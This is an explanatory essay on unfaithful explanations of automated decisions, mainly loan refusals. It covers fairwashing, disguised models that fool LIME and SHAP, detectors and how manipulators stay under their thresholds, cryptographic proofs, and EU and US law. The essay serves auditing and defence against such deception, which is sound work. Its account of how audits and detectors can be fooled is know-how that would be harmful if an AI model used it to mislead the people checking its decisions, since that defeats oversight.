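In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) tested whether people carry an AI's bias into later decisions. Their 294 participants played hiring managers and chose between pairs of candidates. They judged 20 pairs alone, then 20 with an AI's recommendation, then 20 more alone. The AI favoured men for some participants and women for others. Half of the conditions added a counterfactual explanation, for example that the AI would have recommended candidate B if B's education had been better. The explanations cited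 qualifications and never mentioned gender.

Participants followed the AI 70% of the time when the candidates were similarly qualified, and only eight of the 294 noticed the gender bias. In the final round, people who had seen only recommendations leaned the same way as the AI, while those who had also seen counterfactuals leaned the opposite way.

That reversal is still a bias, this time against the group the AI had favoured, so it is not a success for explanations. It is also hard to explain, since hardly anyone knew there was a bias to resist. An experiment by Wang and others, which Goyal and colleagues cite, found that explanations led people to make less fair decisions even when they no longer had the AI. The two experiments used different tasks and explanations, and it is not clear which result is more typical.

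### Telling the two kinds of harm apart

Lower accuracy after an incorrect explanation may mean that the explanation did harm or only that it failed to help. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison with the same advice given without an explanation. The misplaced boxes did harm, because people made more errors with them than with the AI's verdict alone. The incorrect explanations of architecture mostly failed to help, since people scored 86.0% with them and 87.9% with the answer alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Morrison and colleagues and Cabitza and colleagues had no such comparison, so their results could reflect either harm or a missed benefit.

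Wrong advice caused the main harm in the hospital experiment, and the explanations did not reduce it. In the loan experiment, the model was the source of the unfairness, but its predictions were equally biased whether or not people saw explanations. Adding explanations therefore caused the extra unfairness, even though they showed what the model had used.

A fuller design would test both right and wrong advice with no explanation, a correct explanation and an incorrect explanation. It would use the same cases throughout and test people alone before and afterwards. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used part of this design in ten cases. Doctors chose a dose alone, then saw the AI's dose, then saw the dose with an explanation whose features and scores the researchers had shuffled. Because the order was fixed, doctors made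 their last decision on their third look at the patient, and looking again could by itself change the dose they chose.

None of these study designs isolates the effect of unfaithful explanations. Baer and colleagues point out that the experiments on birds, buildings and puzzles measured how well people did with the AI, not whether they understood it. Anna would also react the same way to her two identical refusal letters, so the harm from the false one can appear only when she acts on it. To measure that harm, researchers would have to track what people do in later cases.

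## Technical checks on explanations

How much someone can find out about an explanation depends mostly on what the company lets them see. Anna has only one decision and one letter, while a consumer group can collect thousands of each. An auditor may be able to submit invented applications, and a few investigators get access to the model itself.

### Decisions and explanations from many people

A consumer group can look for pairs of decisions that contradict an explanation. It can also test one person's explanation on other people. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much data this test needs. The paper treats an explanation as a simple rule plus a region where the rule is supposed to hold, which fits LIME and gradient methods but not SHAP. The group finds other people in the region and counts how often the rule gives the decision they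 received.

A sample may contain nobody to whom an explanation applies. Suppose a lender explains that it refuses people who closely resemble Anna in income, age and debts. If one applicant in 1,000 resembles her that closely, a group of 100 applicants has a 90% chance of containing no such person, and finding ten would take about 10,000 applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that in the worst case the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region covered by an explanation. Combining weak evidence from many regions doesn't avoid this requirement.

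The region an explanation covers can be very small. In one constructed example with d features, a linear explanation either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers no more than 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 features, that is fewer than one person in a billion.

Their theorems support a narrower claim than their conclusion that groups of users can never audit explanations. The lower bound means that for any auditor there is some model and set of explanations on which the audit would fail. A companion theorem shows that auditing works when the regions are reasonably large, which they accept can happen in tables with few columns. Even so, passing the test would establish only fidelity. The rule about the bank branch would pass, although the lender's model doesn't use the branch.

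### Comparing a surrogate's mistakes across groups

Rules meant to describe the whole model are easier to test because they apply to everybody. Aïvodji and colleagues found that fairwashed surrogates matched the model nearly as often as those that were not fairwashed, so overall fidelity is little help in telling them apart. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) instead examines whom the mismatches affect. Its detector needs the surrogate's outputs and the decisions the complainants received, but no access to the model.

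In the earlier fairwashing example, the lender's model approved 30 of 50 people in group A and 15 of 50 in group B, while its published rules approved 25 and 20. The table compares those rules with an honest set that also disagrees with the model on ten people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwashed rules: model's approvals that the rules also approve | 25 of 30 (83%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |
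| Fairwashed rules: model's refusals that the rules approve | 0 of 20 (0%) | 5 of 35 (14%) |
| Honest rules: model's approvals that the rules also approve | 27 of 30 (90%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Honest rules: model's refusals that the rules approve | 2 of 20 (10%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |

The honest rules make similar mistakes in both groups. The fairwashed ones err only against group A and only in favour of group B. The detector turns this difference into a single score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

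score = Σ aᵢ · ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here a stands for four numbers for group A, the two rates in the table and their complements, and b stands for the same four numbers for group B. The honest rules score 0.006. The fairwashed rules score infinity because they never refuse anyone in group B whom the model approved. Real data rarely separate honest from fairwashed rules this clearly, so the auditor has to choose a threshold.

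The honest rules also flatter the lender a little, showing a gap of 26 points instead of 30. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that this is normal. If the rules approve a share T of the model's approvals and a share F of its refusals, and both shares are the same in each group, then

visible gap = true gap × (T − F)

With T at 90% and F at 10%, a gap of 30 points looks like 24, so a smaller gap is not in itself evidence of cheating. The paper presents this result as proof that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing while the model is unfair. That claim is too strong, because the argument assumes that the rules never show a larger gap than the model does. A perfect copy would hide nothing, and some mistakes would exaggerate the gap.

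In tests on three datasets, the score rose as the fairwashing became more severe. For decision trees that explained a random forest on the Florida reoffending data, halving the visible gap quadrupled the score.

A manipulator who knows about the detector can search for rules that stay under its threshold. For one model with a racial gap of 21.4 points, rules that showed no gap could pass a threshold of 0.2. The researchers call their detector robust, but even at a stricter threshold of 0.1, this manipulator could hide half of the gap, because the fairest-looking rules that passed showed a gap of 10.7 points.

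With a lower threshold, companies could hide less, but more companies that had done little wrong would be flagged. For the same data and the same types of model and surrogate, the average score was already about 0.10 at 5% fairwashing, the mildest level reported. On the Portuguese marketing data, the corresponding averages were 0.033 at 5% fairwashing and 0.036 at 50%, so the score hardly distinguished the two levels.

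### Queries to the model

An auditor who can submit invented applications can change only Anna's postcode and see the refusal become an approval. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that the company's explanations are useless to an auditor with this access, and that she should ignore them and test the decisions directly. Their argument is convincing for discrimination, where she knows which features to vary, but less so for faults that nobody expects. For example, LIME revealed that a classifier of religious posts relied on the word "Posting", which few people would have thought to test. But the auditor can run LIME herself, and Bordt and colleagues object mainly to letting the company choose and run the method.

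The original theorems on the limits of post-hoc explanations are narrower than some summaries of the field suggest. Anders and colleagues dealt with gradients and two related methods, Le Merrer and Trédan with a customer who sees a single decision, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg with people who cannot choose their own test cases. Popoola and Sheppard's survey describes a permanent barrier that prevents any post-hoc method from certifying that a model applies the same criteria to every group, but its own argument is that observational data cannot settle the matter without causal assumptions. An auditor with query access can go beyond observational data by changing one input and holding the others fixed, though she still can't learn from the model alone why postcode and race are correlated in the world.

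Queries help only if the company answers them with the model it really uses. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) consider a company that gives auditors a special interface to a fairer model. If the answers look fair and agree with each other, auditors cannot detect the switch from the answers alone. The researchers therefore compare the answers with a second source that the company does not tailor to the audit, such as what ordinary users see.

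The two sources need not match perfectly. In a test on census data, the auditor had to guess people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. Wrong guesses alone should produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, compared with about 19 if the company has also altered a tenth of its answers. With 127 comparisons in a total of 750 queries, the method detected manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor must also estimate the error rate of the guesses independently, because a company that supplied the estimate could inflate it to make tampering look like wrong guesses.

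### Making attributions harder to fool

A disguised model can fool LIME and SHAP because it can detect that their altered copies are artificial. An obvious defence is to make the copies more realistic. In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) replaced the random alterations with software that learns which values occur together. For example, ordinary SHAP might pair a large house with a very low price, whereas their version mostly gives large houses high prices. They made the test harder by letting the attacker train the disguise with the same software, and they report that both LIME and SHAP became more robust. IME, an older method that also estimates Shapley values, was already the most robust of the three.

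Using realistic copies makes SHAP harder to manipulate but can also make it less faithful. When SHAP filled in values that usually go together, it attributed Dina's approval partly to her years in work, which her lender's model ignored. If everyone in the listed postcodes uses the same bank branch, realistic copies can never separate the effect of postcode from that of branch. Only an artificial applicant, with one but not the other, can show which one matters.

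*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) keeps the artificial copies but checks the model's answers to them. The auditor collects real cases and the model's decisions on them. For each altered copy, software finds the most similar real cases and measures how much the model's answer differs from its decisions on those cases. If people resembling a copy of Anna were all refused but the copy is approved, the answer is suspicious. Many suspicious answers suggest that the model is disguised, and the auditor can compute the explanation without them. The method exposed features that disguised models had hidden from LIME and SHAP. It requires only one detector, whereas Schneider and colleagues trained 35 models to look for altered highlights. But the auditor needs her own sample of real cases, and the method targets only models that behave differently on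 artificial inputs.

Smoothing helps against networks retrained to produce false saliency maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several noisy copies of an input. When Heo and colleagues retrained a network to falsify these averaged maps, it lost about ten percentage points of accuracy. An auditor might notice a loss of that size, but would have to run the network once for every noisy copy.

Comparing several explanation methods takes little effort and detects manipulation aimed at only one of them. For example, models designed to fool LIME failed to fool SHAP. Comparison would not have detected the networks that Dimanov and colleagues retrained, which fooled six methods at once. Methods also disagree so often without manipulation that disagreement is weak evidence of it.

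Fixing the method and settings in advance stops a company from choosing a convenient explanation for each case. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals to choose from for each person in the German credit data. In their simple example with two groups of people, comparing the same person with everybody instead of with that person's own group moved almost all of the SHAP importance from one feature to the other. An auditor therefore has to fix the comparison group too.

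The company can still influence explanations through its choice of model. A linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes patients, yet SHAP could give quite different explanations for the same prediction depending on which model made it.

### The model itself, or a proof about it

An investigator who has the code, the model and the training data can check whether the company implemented its explanation method properly. She can also retrain the model with other settings to see what changes. Bordt and colleagues point out that there is still no unique correct explanation to compare with the company's, and that she may not have enough staff to examine a system built by a large team.

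Companies often refuse this access to protect their models. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, offer an alternative based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a calculation on secret data is correct without revealing the data. Applied to Anna's loan, it would work as follows:

1. The lender publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes its model's weights without disclosing them. It also fixes the settings for LIME.
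2. Anna sends her application and a random number. The lender combines her number with a secret one to which it has already committed, so neither side can choose the altered copies that LIME will use.
3. The lender returns its decision, the explanation and a proof that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model.
4. Anna's software checks the proof.

The lender can't use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or rerun LIME until it gets a result it likes. In the experiments, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and took up 13 kilobytes. A variant that first finds the nearest point where the decision changes took 4.85 minutes, compared with 1.17 minutes for the matching standard version, but its explanations matched the model's nearby decisions at least as well.

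The models were tiny, however. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the forests had five or six trees. Each proof has to cover 300 runs of the model, so larger models would need more computation. Rounding the networks' weights to suit the cryptography reduced accuracy by about 1%.

A valid proof shows that the lender followed the procedure, but the explanation can still be unfaithful. If the lender commits to the disguised model that decides artificial-looking applications by loan length, LIME will report loan length even when run correctly, and the proof will be valid. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest closing it with a further proof of how the company trained the model.

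Even that would not remove LIME's own approximations. The main reason LIME gives for Anna's refusal can depend on the width of the neighbourhood it samples, so the lender could commit to the width it preferred and prove that the result was computed with it.

### Models that people can read

Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that companies should avoid unfaithful explanations by using models simple enough to read. A completely faithful explanation would be the model itself, so any simpler account must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. Her best-known example is a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences, which predicts rearrest in Florida about as well as the commercial COMPAS score.

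Readable models also make cheating easier to prove. A lender can dismiss a mismatch between its decisions and a surrogate model as an approximation error. But if the lender claims that its published rules are the model, Anna can apply them to her own details, and a single mismatch with the lender's decision shows that the claim is false.

One objection to using simple models is that they are sometimes less accurate. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, a simple formula was right 74% of the time on the German credit dataset, and an opaque model 76%. On the diabetes dataset, the figures were 71% and 74%. Both datasets are small, so these differences could be due to chance, but a two-point gap would mean 20,000 more wrong decisions for a lender with a million applicants. Each lender can measure whether a gap exists before choosing an opaque model.

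Scale is a harder objection to Rudin's advice to use interpretable models instead of explaining black-box ones. Her case is strongest for tabular data such as credit records. Nobody has a list of rules that can hold a conversation, so the advice offers little to someone who wants to know why a chatbot gave an answer.

People can also misread models designed to be readable. Some of the charts that Kaur and colleagues' participants misread described such models, although the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment understood a short set of bail rules well enough that hardly any of them would trust it. Some questions about simple models are also hard for a computer to answer. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) examines how hard it is to select features that are enough to settle a model's output. Under standard assumptions, for decision trees this is harder to do for a single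 case than for all cases at once, while the reverse is true for linear models. These results describe how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so they matter little for a list of three rules.

A dishonest lender could also choose its readable model strategically. For example, it could openly deduct 20 points for using a certain bank branch, knowing that the branch serves the listed postcodes. Anna would have a faithful explanation but still not know that the rule singled out her neighbourhood. Bordt and colleagues expected readable models to resist manipulation better, but in 2022 they knew of no research testing this.

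### What a non-expert can use

Anna can apply published rules to her own case, compare her result with a neighbour's, and ask the lender what it would have decided at another address. Chatbot users are better placed because they can query the model as often as they like. Someone who suspects that it ranked two job candidates by gender can swap the genders and ask again with everything else unchanged. They need to repeat both versions several times because the answer may vary by chance. This tests the answer directly, without relying on the chatbot's explanation, which may be unfaithful even after training to make it more faithful.

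A phone could probably check a cryptographic proof for Anna, but she couldn't judge whether the committed model and settings were sensible. An auditor would have to do that before the lender sent out its first proof. Auditors also need to compare the official interface with what customers see, collect real cases for testing attributions, and measure a surrogate's mistakes in each group. A small group of complainants would include too few people for that last task. In the lending example, the model approved only 15 people in group B, so one more mistake by the rules among them would change the error rate by almost seven percentage points.

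## Explanations as a legal and institutional safeguard

Laws in the EU and the United States require lenders to give reasons for refusing someone like Anna. The reasons are meant to help applicants challenge a refusal, correct a mistake or do better next time. A false or carefully selected reason can defeat all these aims, so the value of each law depends on whether it demands accurate reasons and who can check them.

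### "Meaningful information" under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. This right applies only if the decision is based solely on automated processing, but judges have read that condition broadly. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

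When Bordt and colleagues reviewed the law in 2022, lawyers still disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that it does for automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. The Vienna court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information was false.

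The CJEU ruled that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This amounts to requiring a faithful explanation. If the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described, the company had to explain the real one. The explanation also had to be intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough.

The judgment is less strict about omissions. It suggests that a national court could accept a statement of how far a change in someone's data would have altered the result, which is a counterfactual explanation like Anna's £45,000 letter. But the judgment also says that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and Anna's letter doesn't mention her postcode. A court could reject the letter for that reason, though the lender would have a reasonable defence.

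CK could not check what the company told her. An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers. She could then have compared her case with others, as Anna did when she learned about Ellen's approval. The Vienna court asked whether an explanation had to be detailed enough for the person to verify it, but the CJEU did not require this. If a company objects that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which can then verify the explanation and decide how much the person may see.

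Someone who receives a false explanation can go to court and claim compensation, but this can take years. An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019. Vienna's city council then refused to enforce the ruling, even though the company had given the complainant, CK, no further information. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the Vienna court's questions in February 2025, and the case then returned to that court.

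The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions and guarantees human review of them. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the member states seemed to have dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will now negotiate with the other EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing text applies until those talks produce a new law.

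### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers high-risk uses of AI, even when the decision isn't fully automated. If a loan officer had seriously weighed the model's output before refusing Anna, Article 86 might help her where the GDPR could not. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one like it, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

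Article 86 does not expressly require accuracy, though a lender that named the wrong factor could hardly claim to have explained the main elements of its decision. Anna could complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, as the online guide *Section 4* notes. Equality bodies can obtain a company's documents through the same authority. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that in mid-2026 several member states had not yet appointed authorities to supervise certain AI systems. Each state also sets its own penalties, so the penalty for a false explanation may vary by country.

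It is unclear whether Anna could use this right yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. Article 86 is in a chapter that the regulation did not postpone, so on its face the right has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed. The Act also exempts systems already in use before the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. Anna therefore probably has no usable right until December 2027, or for longer if her lender keeps its present model.

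### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since long before current AI systems. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, entitle refused applicants to the specific principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, explained in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) how this requirement applies to complex models.

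The official interpretations quoted in the circular are more explicit about faithfulness than the other rules. Reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must give the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant won't see its relevance, so the reason must be faithful even if it isn't plausible.

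These rules prohibit several kinds of misleading explanation. A lender may not give a placebic explanation, such as saying only that an applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. If a form doesn't list the real reason, the lender may not just tick the nearest one, and Massachusetts accused the student loan company Earnest of something close to this. A letter that gave only Anna's income as the reason would also break the rules, because it would leave out her postcode. But a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it could list her postcode without telling her that it had lowered her score by 20 points.

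The circular also warned lenders about post-hoc explanations. Because these only approximate a model, lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible with models that are hard to interpret. Lenders can't use not understanding their own model as a defence.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, so its warning about post-hoc methods is no longer official guidance. The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change, so a lender that gives false reasons can still be liable. As in the EU, an applicant who sees only the letter would usually need a regulator or a court to find out that the reasons were false.

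### The argument from opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues argue that duties like these cannot achieve their purpose if companies meet them with post-hoc explanations. Their argument has four main premises:

1. The company and the person affected have opposed interests, because the person could use an honest explanation against the company.
2. A complex model has no single true reason for a decision, so many different explanations are defensible.
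3. The company chooses among these explanations, and an outsider has no objective grounds for preferring another.
4. People can use an explanation to contest a decision or do better next time only if it is true.

If all four hold, the company can pick whichever explanation is hardest to challenge. The person may even be worse off, because the explanation makes the decision look objective.

Anna and her lender have opposed interests if the lender has broken the law, but in other cases their interests partly coincide. If the lender had recorded somebody else's debts against her, it would have lost a good customer, and an accurate explanation would help both of them find the mistake. Bordt and colleagues also point out that a company has more reason to be truthful if it expects to deal with the same person again, whereas a loan refusal is often a single exchange. But the lender deals with its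 regulator for years, so regular checks on its letters would give it a reason to be accurate even with applicants it will never see again.

There is good evidence that explanations are not unique. In one study, SHAP scores for a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same classifier trained on random labels. The researchers also generated counterfactuals for a typical person in the German credit data. Fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for a different model that had made the same decision.

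Some explanations can be shown to be wrong, because some questions about a model have definite answers. If a lender refuses Anna a loan, these include whether its model received her postcode and whether changing the postcode would reverse the refusal. The EU right to know which data a company used depends on facts of this kind. The US duty to give the *principal* reasons is harder to meet, because it requires a ranking, and explanation methods often rank features differently. A lender could comply in good faith and still give different reasons depending on its software. Legislators could reduce this problem by asking for facts that have definite answers, such as which inputs the model used and which single changes would have reversed the decision.

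Companies can choose how they explain their decisions partly because of how the laws are written. The CJEU lets them find "simple ways" to do so. A regulator could instead prescribe the explanation method and its settings. Companies would then have less freedom, but they would still choose their own models.

The premise about truth is right about false explanations of the model, but a true explanation can also fail, as the £45,000 letter does. An explanation that the lender chose to suit itself can still help the applicant. If the lender writes that she missed three loan payments and she has missed none, she can prove the mistake whatever else the model used. The US duty exists partly to let applicants correct such mistakes.

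The argument is therefore strong where a company wants to hide discrimination. But Bordt and colleagues go too far when they conclude that explanations of individual decisions are either trivial or harmful whenever interests conflict. Someone in dispute with a lender can still benefit from learning that the lender has the wrong facts about them.

### What a duty to explain can still achieve

One reply to Bordt and colleagues is that people need reasons to contest a decision. A business manual published by the Austrian Social Ministry (2025) calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or taking legal action. Even a false explanation may help, as it did in CK's case. She had been refused for poor credit and then received a score that indicated very good credit, which plainly contradicted the refusal. If the company had been free to say nothing, she would have had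 less to challenge. But a more careful company would have sent her an explanation that fitted the refusal.

Requiring explanations also creates liability, because a company that gives a false reason in writing can be penalised for it. Whether this deters anyone depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a lender gains £1 million by hiding a rule based on postcodes and has a 2% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed £50 million to make hiding the rule unprofitable on average. By comparison, the lender Earnest settled for $2.5 million. Liability for false statements also doesn't affect a lender that gives some true reasons and leaves out others. The US rule against leaving out a principal reason is more useful here, though it too depends on somebody finding out what the model did.

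Data protection authorities in the EU can require a company to hand over all the information they need. Bordt and colleagues advise ignoring the company's explanations and testing its decisions directly, which is sound advice once an investigation is under way. But regulators can't investigate every lender, and explanations that contradict each other or the lender's decisions can help them choose which lenders to investigate.

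Explanations can also help developers, as Bordt and colleagues accept. A developer looking for errors has no reason to prefer a flattering explanation to an informative one. But a developer's interest in accuracy differs from an applicant's interest in fair treatment. If people in the listed postcodes default more often, the developer may discover the postcode rule and keep it. Developers' internal explanations could still help outsiders, because a regulator could compare them with the letters sent to applicants.

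### Anna's refusal under four safeguards

Suppose Anna's lender is subject to only one safeguard. The table shows what each safeguard could reveal about the lender's refusal and what it could do for Anna.

| Safeguard | What it could reveal | What it could do for Anna | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | Whatever reason the lender gives | Help her correct a false record or plan a new application | The lender can leave out the postcode |
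| Outcome statistics | Among people earning from £25,000 to just under £45,000, the lender approves everyone outside the listed postcodes and nobody inside them | Support a complaint | Somebody has to think of comparing postcodes |
| Independent audit | Changing only her postcode turns the refusal into an approval | Lead to an order to reconsider her case | The auditor needs access to the model the lender really uses |
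| Human review | Circumstances that the model did not consider | Get her the loan | The postcode rule stays in place for everyone else |

Outcome statistics don't depend on the lender's account of its model. They can show that one ethnic group gets fewer loans even if nobody has guessed that postcodes are responsible. But a gap in approvals does not by itself show why it exists, since the groups may also differ in income. The table therefore compares only people in the same income range.

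Measuring a gap between ethnic groups requires data that a lender may not have. The 2026 changes to the AI Act let more companies process sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the new provision lets companies outside the high-risk category decide whether to look for bias.

Human review is the only one of the four that could directly get Anna the loan. When a company makes an automated decision under a contract or with someone's consent, the GDPR gives that person the right to have a human intervene, to present their case and to contest the decision. The reviewer can consider facts that the model never received, such as a new permanent job. For the review to be useful, the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the model and access to the real reason for the refusal. A reviewer who sees only the explanation sent to Anna may agree that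 her income is too low.

Review also helps only people who ask for it. In the group of 100 applicants, the lender refused five people because of their postcodes. If each has a one-in-ten chance of requesting a review, there is a 59% chance that none of them will. An audit that led the lender to drop the rule would help all five, including those who had believed their letters.

The four safeguards are more useful together. Anna would know to mention her postcode at the review if the lender's letter were accurate, and the prospect of an audit would give the lender a reason to send an accurate letter.
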